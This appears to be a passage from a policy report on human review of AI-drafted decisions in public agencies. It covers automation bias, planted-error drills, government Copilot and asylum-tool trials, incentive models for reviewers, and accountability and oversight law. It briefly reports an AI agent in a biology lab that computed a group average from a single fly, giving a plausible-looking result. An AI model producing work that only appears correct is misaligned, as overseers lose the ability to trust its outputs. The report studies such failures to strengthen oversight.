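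The targeted scheme also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. If the system confidently treats a back payment as monthly income, the reviewer earns nothing extra for checking that draft. Public agencies usually pay fixed salaries, so it might be more practical to count time spent on justified corrections towards a reviewer's target. An expert would have to confirm each correction, since rewarding every disagreement would encourage reviewers to reject sound drafts.

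### Changing the workflow

These remedies mostly try to make the reviewer more careful. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that organisations also need to change the conditions in which she works. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent, asked to calculate the average speed of a group of flies, used a single fly to represent the whole group, and the result happened to fall within the accepted range. The scientists found the fault only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer. Similarly, a benefits draft could show the right amount this month but rely on a rule that will give the wrong amount next month.

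Checking every step would take too long, so Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few cues that reveal a serious problem. One of the scientists plotted the movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks, so he could see at a glance if something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. In the benefits office, the software could show the draft's income figure next to the figures for the previous three months. A back payment mistakenly counted as monthly income would then stand out.

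They also want organisations to specify who can stop a system, have its work redone, inspect its records and contest an output before anyone relies on it. Staff need time for this as part of their job, and contracts with suppliers should guarantee access to records and independent assessment. The power to stop the system matters because correcting individual cases leaves the fault in place, as in Allegheny County. A benefits reviewer who finds a misread back payment should be able to have the office hold every draft that involves a back payment. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how oversight can fail, but it doesn't measure how much any of these changes would improve detection.

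Some workflows discourage officials from disagreeing with the system they use. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes the system's risk estimate needs a second person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, though the extra step may not be the reason. An agency can reduce the imbalance between changing an estimate and approving it by also sending a random sample of approvals for a second check.

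A second check works best if the second person hasn't seen the draft. *Check the box!* reports that in the flight simulation where people benefited from learning about automation bias, crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Experience offers only partial protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. A blind second check takes as much work as deciding the claim from the beginning, so an office would probably have to limit it to refusals or to types of claims that reviewers often get wrong.

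### The case for less human review

If none of this restores detection, an agency might do better to review fewer drafts. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study of several hundred radiologists in which the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Radiologists with access to the AI did no better on average than those without it. They gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. In the experiment with meals, people with AI help also did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. Buçinca and colleagues cite similar results for medical treatment, loan defaults and fake reviews, all tasks in which the AI was more accurate than people working alone.

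Review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI gets 200 of 10,000 drafts wrong, and reviewers catch 30 percent of those, or 60. Suppose they also wrongly reject 1 percent of the 9,800 correct drafts, or 98. If more than 60 of those 98 rejections lead to wrong decisions, the office would make fewer mistakes without the reviewers. If reviewers instead caught 80 percent of the wrong drafts, they would remove 160 errors, and review would reduce total errors even if all 98 rejections led to mistakes.

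Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology study, suggests automating decisions when the AI has high confidence and giving people the harder cases. This makes sense only if people do well on those cases. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* reports that on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers adopted the incorrect ones more often than not. An agency that sends hard cases to its staff should probably withhold the AI's draft, at least at first.

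Averages also leave out severity. If the office automated 9,000 high-confidence drafts and 0.5 percent of them were wrong, 45 errors would take effect unseen, and some of them might be wrongful refusals. An agency should count serious errors separately and begin by automating decisions that it can easily reverse. Automating awards also carries risk, because a claimant who has spent an overpayment can be in serious trouble when the office asks for it back.

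Agencies have reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. As Vicente and Matute note, European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. That right doesn't depend on whether an official would be more accurate. A person can also listen to a claimant whose circumstances don't fit the form. But a reviewer who approves 20 drafts a day without opening the files offers claimants little of this. Agencies might serve claimants better by doing fewer reviews and spending more time on each.

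The evidence supports less routine review where the AI has been shown to be more accurate than staff and its mistakes are minor and reversible. High average accuracy alone is not enough reason to let the system issue refusals without human involvement.

### A sample escalation rule

Before testing starts, an agency should decide how it will respond to a poor result. Otherwise, managers who depend on the time saved will be tempted to explain the result away. The rule below is for the invented office with 30 reviewers and about 66 planted errors per half-year. The office aims for a detection rate of 80 percent and regards 50 percent as the minimum for calling review a safeguard.

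With so few tests, the measured rate could be as low as about 70 percent by chance when the true rate is 80, so the office investigates only results below about 70 percent. Reviewers would also need to catch at least 41 of the 66 errors (62 percent) for the office to be reasonably sure that they catch at least half.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Detection below 70%, unaided accuracy steady | Redesign: show the source beside each key figure, ask for the income before showing the draft, and lower hourly targets |
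| Detection below 70%, unaided accuracy also lower, claims no harder | Retrain: cover the rules and the system's usual mistakes, then assign two unaided claims a week with feedback |
| Reviewers often miss one serious type of error | Second check: have someone who hasn't seen the draft decide claims of that type |
| Detection below 62% | Second check on every refusal, starting immediately, while the office looks for the cause |
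| Detection still below 62% at the next test | Withdraw the AI, or withdraw the claim that human review is a safeguard |

More than one row can apply. The office should test again three months after a redesign or retraining, with enough planted errors to give a clear answer, and at six months to see whether any improvement has lasted. It should also check the false alarm rate each time.

The choice in the last row depends on how the AI performs alone. The office should have experts compare the AI's unreviewed drafts with decisions staff made without AI, counting wrongful refusals and other serious errors separately. If the AI makes more serious errors than staff do, the office should withdraw it and decide claims by hand. If it makes fewer, and the law permits automated decisions of that kind, the office can keep it but should tell claimants and auditors that the AI's drafts become decisions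 without an effective human check.

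## Weighing time saved against errors missed

An agency needs to know what it would give up before it withdraws an AI system or slows its reviewers down to make them more careful. Several governments have published estimates of the time that AI saves their staff, but they have rarely measured how many of the AI's errors those staff miss.

### What governments have counted

In the largest British trial, 20,000 employees of 12 government bodies had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, for the last three months of 2024. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025), the 7,115 users who answered a survey saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Users picked a range of time saved, and analysts took its midpoint, except that they counted the top range, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. Nobody timed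 the work, and the trial had no comparison group. Some users said they worried about incorrect information and about depending on AI, but the trial did not test whether they caught the tool's mistakes.

The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), it surveyed 1,716 head-office staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it about the time they spent on eight routine tasks, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. This figure depends heavily on one adjustment. The estimate was 10 minutes with no adjustments, and it rose from 11 to 19 only when analysts allowed for people's interest in AI. The figure also seems to be an average per type of task. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average 19, but they add up to more than two and a half hours a day, and only 30 percent of users said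 they saved more than one hour.

The department measured quality by asking staff how satisfied they were with their own work. Their answers can't reveal missed errors, because a person who misses an error has no reason to be dissatisfied.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) measured time more carefully. The department issued 1,000 licences for three months and analysed 300 diaries in which staff recorded a week of tasks. If someone did not use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, analysts counted the time as lost. Staff saved an average of 1.3 hours on each report or briefing they drafted, but lost 0.6 hours each time they used Copilot for scheduling.

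The department also ran a small test in which six people with Copilot and five without it did short tasks. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
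| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With 11 people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, people with Copilot finished the slides almost eight minutes sooner but much less accurately, which shows why time saved can mislead on its own.

In the diaries, 22 percent of staff said they had come across false or misleading information that Copilot presented as fact, and 43 percent said they had not. Some of the 43 percent may have received false information without noticing. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this.

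In 2024, 218 Australian Treasury staff used Copilot for 14 weeks. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) relied on surveys, focus groups and case studies, and did not measure the time saved. It estimated that a mid-level employee would have to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence, but this break-even figure leaves out the cost of any mistakes. The evaluation treated long-term outcomes as out of scope because the trial was so short. In the wider Australian government trial, one participant feared that Copilot could cause staff "to lack deep knowledge of topics", according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. A trial of another tool, GovAI Chat, began in April 2026 with room for 5,000 staff over eight weeks. The Department of Finance expected insights on usability,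 accessibility, value and security, a list that does not mention whether users catch errors.

### The asylum pilots

The British Home Office has tested AI on work much closer to that of the benefits office. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts and the other searches for policy information about applicants' home countries. In two eight-week phases, officials with the summaries logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. A minister cited these two savings in March 2026 when a member of Parliament asked about the merits of using AI to process asylum applications (*Asylum*, Norris, 2026).

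Before the pilot, specialists read every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but it meant the pilot could not show whether officials would have caught the faulty summaries. The Home Office interviewed users to look into over-reliance, and none of those interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. However, people are poor judges of their own reliance on AI.

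Reviewers also checked samples of decisions and found that similar shares met the quality standard with and without each tool. The samples were far too small to rule out a harmful change. If 5 percent of decisions were wrong without the tool and 6 percent were wrong with it, the Home Office would have needed to check about 8,100 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, based on the formula for comparing two percentages. The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring early in any rollout and a full evaluation after deployment.

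The table compares the trials. None of them measured users' detection rates or tested how well staff worked without the AI afterwards.

| Trial | Users and length | Time saved | Evidence about mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 British government bodies | 20,000 for three months | 26 minutes a day (survey) | Comments from users |
| Work and pensions | 3,549 for six months | 19 minutes a day (survey with comparison group) | Satisfaction with own work |
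| Business and trade | 1,000 for three months | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost per task (diaries) | Small marked test, errors users recalled |
| Australian Treasury | 218 for 14 weeks | Not measured | Comments from users |
| Asylum summaries | 60, then 45, for eight weeks each | 23 minutes a case (case logs) | Sample of decisions, interviews |
| Asylum policy search | 50 between October and December | 37 minutes a case (case logs) | Sample of decisions, interviews |

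### A simple account

To decide whether the time saved is worth the risk, an agency can put both on one scale:

Net value = value of time saved − (extra undetected errors × average harm per error) − cost of monitoring

"Extra" means compared with what the agency would otherwise do, such as work without AI or keep an older model. Suppose the newer model in the benefits office lets reviewers finish each draft six minutes sooner. Over 10,000 drafts, that saves 1,000 hours, worth £40,000 at £40 an hour. But 40 more errors reach claimants, as in the earlier comparison of the two models. If each error does £1,000 of harm on average, the harm cancels out the saving, even before the office pays for monitoring.

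The office may not know the average harm per error, but it can calculate how large that harm must be to cancel the gain. The table shows this break-even harm for 10,000 drafts, again before monitoring costs.

| Time saved per draft | 20 extra errors | 40 extra errors | 80 extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | £1,000 | £500 | £250 |
| 6 minutes | £2,000 | £1,000 | £500 |
| 12 minutes | £4,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 |

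Someone who knows the work can then judge whether a typical error does more than £1,000 of harm. A misspelt street name clearly does less, while a refusal that leaves a family without housing support for several months does more.

By the same calculation, the 23 minutes saved by the asylum summaries are worth about £15 per case at £40 an hour. If the summaries led to one more wrong decision in every hundred, that saving would be wiped out once each wrong decision did about £1,500 of harm. The harm could easily be greater, because a wrongful refusal can lead to an appeal or to someone's return to a country where they are in danger. The pilot could not have detected an increase of one wrong decision per hundred.

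Time saved also has its full value only if staff use it well. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used it for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. But the account leaves out one benefit to claimants, who might get decisions sooner from an office with 1,000 spare hours.

Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent requires 290 planted errors. If each takes half an hour of an expert's time and 20 minutes of a reviewer's, a round of tests takes about 240 hours and costs nearly £10,000, a quarter of the £40,000 gain. The number of planted errors depends on the size of the decline the office wants to detect and hardly at all on its caseload, so an agency with 100,000 drafts would spend the same £10,000 to protect a gain of £400,000. Small offices therefore have a strong reason to share the cost.

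Monitoring is worth paying for only if the results can change what the office does. Suppose reviewers have a one-in-five chance of having become careless enough to let through 100 extra errors, each costing £1,000, in the next 10,000 drafts. Monitoring would save an average of £16,000 if the tests revealed this carelessness four times in five and the office could then prevent the errors, but it would save nothing if managers did not act on the results.

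### Late, unequal and unpriced harm

The office sees the time savings immediately but may learn of a wrongful refusal only after an appeal many months later. Errors may also create costs for another organisation. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, argues that errors by the asylum tools could add to court backlogs, in which case the Home Office would save time partly by making more work for the courts. The group offers no estimate of this cost, but an account that covers only the agency's own budget would miss it.

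Gradual loss of vigilance or skill creates a similar problem. Suppose the AI saves £40,000 every year, but lets through 20 extra errors in the first year, 40 in the second and 60 in the third. If each error costs £1,000, the office gains £20,000 in the first year, breaks even in the second and loses £20,000 in the third. A 14-week trial would end while the office was still gaining. The agency should therefore repeat the calculation with new test results instead of assuming that the first year's error count will last.

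An average also hides how unevenly the harm falls. Forty errors with an average harm of £1,000 could be 36 that cost £50 each and four that cost £9,550 each. Those four might all affect self-employed claimants, or people who can't easily appeal. A loss of £200 matters more to a claimant with no savings than to the agency. Because the agency keeps the time savings while claimants bear most of the harm, the net benefit can be positive even though claimants are worse off. The agency can at least show gains and losses separately for each group.

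Some harms, such as losing a home or being sent back to persecution, can't sensibly be given a monetary value. An agency can instead set a maximum number of wrongful refusals and look for ways to save time within that limit. It still has to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. People can also challenge a limit more easily than a monetary value hidden in a spreadsheet.

### Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox

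The number of extra errors depends partly on whether reviewers have a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that this reason weakens as AI improves. According to the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, their *human-AI contracting paradox* is that motivating people to keep looking for errors costs an organisation much more when errors become rare.

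A simplified version shows why. A reviewer receives a payment w whenever the final decision is correct. Checking a draft costs her e in time and effort, the AI makes errors at rate p, and checking finds a share q of them. If she approves drafts unread, her decisions are correct with probability 1 − p. If she checks, the probability rises to 1 − p + pq. Checking therefore adds only pq to her chance of being paid, and it is worth her while only if

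w ≥ e / (p × q)

Suppose checking a decision takes three minutes of an official's time, worth £2, and finds 80 percent of errors. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, checking is worth the time only when the payment at stake is at least £50. If the AI is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, that threshold rises to £500.

Nearly all of that money rewards the reviewer for the AI's accuracy. At the higher error rate, she would collect an average of £47.50 per draft without reading anything. Checking would raise this to £49.50, and the extra £2 would just cover her effort. A fine for wrong decisions would avoid paying her for the AI's work, but it would have to be equally large. Few people would accept a possible £500 fine on a draft that takes minutes to review. Careful reviewers would sometimes pay it too, because they still miss 20 percent of errors.

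The simplification treats checking as all or nothing and assumes the reviewer cares only about money. It also assumes the agency eventually learns whether each decision was correct, which is optimistic for casework.

Checking also becomes less valuable to everyone else as errors become rarer. Spending £2 to check a draft is worthwhile only if it prevents at least £2 of expected harm. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, this gives the same threshold of £500 of harm from the average error. If most errors are trivial, the agency can sensibly let checking lapse. The paradox is a problem when an error does thousands of pounds of harm to a claimant but the reviewer has much less than £500 at stake.

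Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might rationally delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. They consider an AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses a more attractive option. If a system is wrong in 0.5 percent of drafts, and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 5 percent. The required payment there is £50 again, and reviewers can skip the other drafts.

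### Paying for planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of the result and propose a way to avoid it. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking. The worker finds more errors with more effort, but each increase in effort is harder to make than the last and uncovers fewer additional errors.

The paper first shows that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and workers don't mind risk, the expected payment needed to keep them checking must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, as in the simple version. It then covers any payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target or for agreeing with other workers. The payment must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly, in proportion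 to the logarithm of 1/p if workers don't mind risk. When the error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 percent, this minimum rises by about 77 percent, whereas a payment proportional to 1/p rises tenfold. The proof therefore leaves open whether a better rule could make the problem fairly mild at the error rates agencies face.

Their solution uses planted errors as an incentive, whereas reliance drills use them mainly as a test. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a random share of tasks and pays workers a bonus for each one they correct. In the benefits office, if 5 percent of drafts contain a planted error and checking finds 80 percent of them, a £50 bonus makes checking worthwhile. Reviewers who check earn it on 4 percent of drafts, so the office pays an average of £2 per draft, which equals the cost of checking. Paying for correct decisions instead would cost about £500 per draft when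 the AI is wrong 0.5 percent of the time.

The bonus doesn't have to rise as the AI improves, because the office decides how often to plant errors. In Yin and colleagues' simplest example, the share of errors a worker detects equals the planting rate times the bonus, in units where full effort costs 0.5. With a planting rate of 5 percent, a bonus of 16 leads the worker to detect 80 percent of errors, whatever the AI's error rate.

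An office could instead pay reviewers a bonus for each natural error they correct. The average cost would also be £2 per draft, but each bonus would have to be £500 when the AI errs 0.5 percent of the time. An expert would also have to confirm every correction, because the office would not know the right answer in advance, as it does with planted errors.

The scheme makes the demanding assumptions that workers know the planting rate and the bonus, correctly calculate what effort is worth, and can't recognise a planted error without checking the draft. It also assumes that they never change a correct answer to a wrong one, so the model has no false alarms. A real office would have to penalise workers for rejecting correct drafts.

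Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on a political survey and protein data, where the aim was to estimate a statistic from labels that people had checked. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, it matched the precision of the alternatives at about 80 percent lower cost on the survey and 70 percent lower on the protein data. But the workers in these tests were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes. The results show how much the scheme could save if people behaved that way, and experiments with real reviewers would be needed to show whether they do.

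### Rational over-delegation

Even a worker who wants to do a good job may check less than the employer would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how carefully to check the AI's answer. She weighs the chance of success against her effort. Her employer cares more about failures and less about her effort, so her best choice may be bad for the employer.

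In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer. The employer counts only 30 percent of the worker's effort as a loss. The table gives the results if doing the task by hand takes the worker 2 points of effort.

| | Value to worker | Value to employer |
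|---|---|---|
| Task done by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Poor checker with AI | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Good checker with AI | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The poor checker finds so few errors per unit of effort that she does best by accepting the AI's answer unread, which gains her 0.6 points and loses her employer 2. The good checker finds 59 percent of the AI's errors, and she and her employer both gain. Neither worker is biased or mistaken about the AI's accuracy, so a warning about automation bias would not change what either of them does.

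In this model, the worker always does best by either doing every task by hand or delegating every task, so small differences can cause abrupt changes. The poor checker does the task herself if it takes 1.3 points of effort by hand, but if it takes 1.5 points, she delegates everything and checks nothing, and the value to her employer drops from 7.1 to 4.9. An agency that expects checking to decline slowly might therefore see it drop suddenly after raising its targets or making the approve button easier to reach.

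A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. With the same settings, the poor checker works by hand if the AI is 50 percent accurate. At 65 percent she delegates, and her employer loses 2 points. The employer is better off again only when the AI's accuracy passes about 73 percent. Many current systems may already have passed the equivalent point for routine claims, in which case unread approvals would do less damage than this example suggests.

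Huang and colleagues model a single decision, so their workers don't get tired, learn or lose skills. Their results show that workers can check poorly even without these changes, but not how often this happens.

### Salaried officials

Officials usually earn a fixed salary, so nobody pays the benefits reviewer £50 for a correct decision. Her incentives come mainly from caseload targets and appraisals, and also from her concern for claimants and her professional standards. The models leave out her concern and her standards, which can matter a great deal. In Allegheny County, call workers corrected many wrong scores without extra pay. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon think professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. There is too little evidence on officials to settle this.

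The formula still helps to show how a target can discourage checking. If the reviewer handles 20 drafts a day and spends three minutes checking each one, she uses an hour that she could have spent on almost three more drafts. Her manager sees the lower output the same week, but a missed error may surface only on appeal, and the office may never trace it to her. If the office traces one in ten missed errors, and the AI is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, being caught would have to cost her the equivalent of £5,000 to make checking worth her while. A mention of successful appeals in her appraisal is unlikely to matter that much to her.

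Counting the planted errors that reviewers catch towards their appraisals would make the consequences of missing one more certain, but the rewards would have to be large unless errors were planted often, which takes expert time. If one draft in a thousand contained a planted error, which is enough to monitor a large office, each catch would have to be worth £2,500 to the reviewer. At one in twenty, a catch would have to be worth only £50, but each reviewer would meet about one planted error a day, and preparing 220 new ones a year would take an expert 110 hours per reviewer. Individual scores would also give reviewers a reason to game the system, so the scheme probably suits data labelling, where tasks are short and paid per item, better than casework.

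A benefits agency can more easily reduce the penalty for checking drafts than increase the reward. If its targets allow three minutes to check each draft, reviewers no longer fall behind by doing so, and even a modest sense of duty may be enough to make them check. This would use half of the six minutes saved per draft, at a cost of £20,000 over 10,000 drafts. At £1,000 of harm per error, the extra time is worthwhile if it prevents at least 20 of the 40 additional errors.

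## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

Spatola wants agencies to watch for a slow loss of responsibility as well as of vigilance. "Loss of responsibility" can mean that the reviewer feels less answerable for the decisions she approves, that she can't give reasons for them, or that she takes the blame for errors she had no real chance of catching. Fixing one of these can make another worse. Disciplining reviewers for missed errors may make them feel more answerable, but it will also punish those who have only a minute for each draft for errors they had no time to catch.

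### Measuring each kind of loss

| What is lost | In the benefits office | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being answerable | The reviewer thinks of a refusal as the system's decision | Survey at launch and every six months |
| Ability to give reasons | She can't explain why the claimant's income is too high | Blind grading of her written reasons |
| Control that matches the blame | Her manager blames her for an error she had no time to look for | Checks of her time, evidence and authority to override |

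Wilkins (2019), in the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found no existing way to measure accountability and proposed a single question that asks people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how prepared they are to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Forty people then played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores, but their answers to the question did not reliably differ. The question may be a poor measure of accountability. A reviewer might feel well prepared for an interview because she has left the thinking to an AI system that supplied fluent reasons with its draft.

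In *Automation*, an older report for NASA, Skitka measured this more directly by having students rate whether a monitoring aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for parts of a simulated flight. A benefits office could ask reviewers whether the draft lets them leave the income calculation to the system. It should then check whether reviewers who agree also miss more planted errors, since people often misjudge their own reliance. An outside researcher could link the two sets of results by code number, so that managers never see anyone's answers.

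To measure whether reviewers can give reasons, the office could pick decided claims at random and ask the reviewer, on the same day, to explain the outcome in a few sentences. She would have the file but not the AI's draft, so she could not copy its reasons. Experts would grade whether she used the right facts, applied the right rule and dealt with any evidence pointing the other way. They would also grade explanations of claims decided without AI, without knowing which claims had involved AI. The office would need about 59 explanations in each group to detect a drop from 90 percent adequate to 70 percent, according to the formula for comparing two percentages.

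For the third kind of loss, the office can compare what it expects of reviewers with what it lets them do. If a proper check takes three minutes and the target allows one, the reviewer doesn't have meaningful control. Tight schedules seem to be common. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who studies government algorithms, told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to get through, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. The office should also count how many more steps an override takes than an approval, and how often supervisors reverse overrides. These counts would test whether override rights work in practice, as Spatola demands.

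### Whether accountability makes people check

If feeling answerable makes people check more carefully, an agency has an inexpensive way to catch more errors. The first experiments came from 1990s research on cockpit automation. In the basic task, as Skitka describes it, eighty students tracked a target, followed their position on a map and watched four gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

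The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81 percent when it was 94 percent. The group with the aid still got more of the 100 events right (89 compared with 84), because the aid helped with the other events.

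In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability in a similar task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than those who did not. What people have to answer for probably matters. If an office asks reviewers to justify only how many claims they close, it makes them accountable for speed, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that they would catch more errors as a result.

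*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

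The researchers had less success with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did differ from the others, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

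The researchers did not assign these people to feel accountable, though. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case making a pilot feel more accountable would not necessarily make her check more. The results for imposed accountability, which the researchers did control, are better evidence of what an agency could achieve by changing its rules, and imposing accountability didn't work with pilots. One possible reason is that pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so a further reminder adds little. Caseworkers may be more like pilots than like students in this respect.

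A review that Wilkins cites found that accountability usually helps most when people know, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know their audience's views. An office could apply this by telling reviewers that an outside expert will ask them about a few randomly chosen decisions each month. Wilkins also points out that the experiments were short and that nobody knows how long the effects last. An interview's effect on vigilance might fade within months, so the office should measure detection again before relying on that effect.

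### The moral crumple zone

Making people more accountable is fair only if they can influence the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

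Her main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known about problems with the plant's filters and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

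On Flight 447, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. The manufacturer already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight, so they had little practice flying by hand.

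Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had given no dose. The manufacturer received most of the blame. The comparison suggests checking what information a system gave its operator before blaming the operator.

| Accident | Did the operators know of a problem? | What limited them |
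|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Only from patients who felt pain | The screen showed that no dose had been given |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Too little information and authority |
| Flight 447 | Partly | Confusing alarms, controls that hid each pilot's actions, little manual practice |

The benefits reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the refusal, but the supplier chose the model, the agency set the hourly target, and a software designer put the payslip three clicks away. If a newspaper reports the case, "caseworker misread payslip" is a simpler explanation than any of those decisions.

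Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame, and she writes more about public perceptions than legal liability. She also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* links negligence to a weak form of the bias, in which someone follows a system without looking at contrary evidence that is readily available. On this view, a reviewer who had time and an open payslip beside the draft might deserve criticism for ignoring it, but if the target left her no time to look, the evidence was hardly available to her.

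Planted errors can help an office judge whether a reviewer was at fault. Suppose a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal based on a misread back payment. If 24 of her 30 colleagues miss the same kind of error in a drill under the same targets, the office can infer very little about her from the mistake, and it should look at the software and the workload. If only two miss it, the office has better grounds for asking what she did differently. Drill results could make unfair blame more likely, though, if managers treated one missed error as proof of carelessness.

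### Oversight rules that protect the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them. Second, because of this, the policies make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable model by pointing to the official who reviews it, and when something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the agency and the supplier to frontline staff.

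He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight after adoption. For the benefits office, the evidence could be a test on old claims before launch. If reviewers caught only 40 percent of the errors, the office could no longer describe their review as the main protection for claimants.

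The first flaw is well supported by evidence for some tasks but not all. Call workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's wrong scores, so a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms would be too strong. The second is harder to test, because a survey of policies can show what they rely on but not whether agencies would have rejected a bad system if they hadn't been able to promise human review. The argument is plausible mainly because a reviewer is usually much cheaper than a better model, and because few of the people who approve a system ask how many errors its reviewers catch.

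Ruschemeier (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, argues that European law divides decisions into fully automated and human ones and regulates the fully automated ones much more strictly. Decisions made with a system that only makes suggestions count as human, even if officials nearly always accept the suggestions. She considers the risk greatest where officials routinely make many similar decisions, as in job placement or benefits. One system can influence all of those decisions, so its errors also affect more people than any one official's would.

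Legal systems count on human decisions to make administration fair and accurate. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, a lawyer and a researcher who worked with her on automation bias, conclude that because of this bias, human decisions no longer do so reliably. In a project poster, *Verifizierbarkeit als minimale Anforderung für Human Oversight*, they make it the minimum requirement for human oversight that the user can verify the system's output. They say this depends on how complex the output is to verify, the user's ability to verify it, and the working conditions. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another, so an expert reviewer with no access to the payslip is no better a safeguard than a novice who can see it but doesn't know the income rules.

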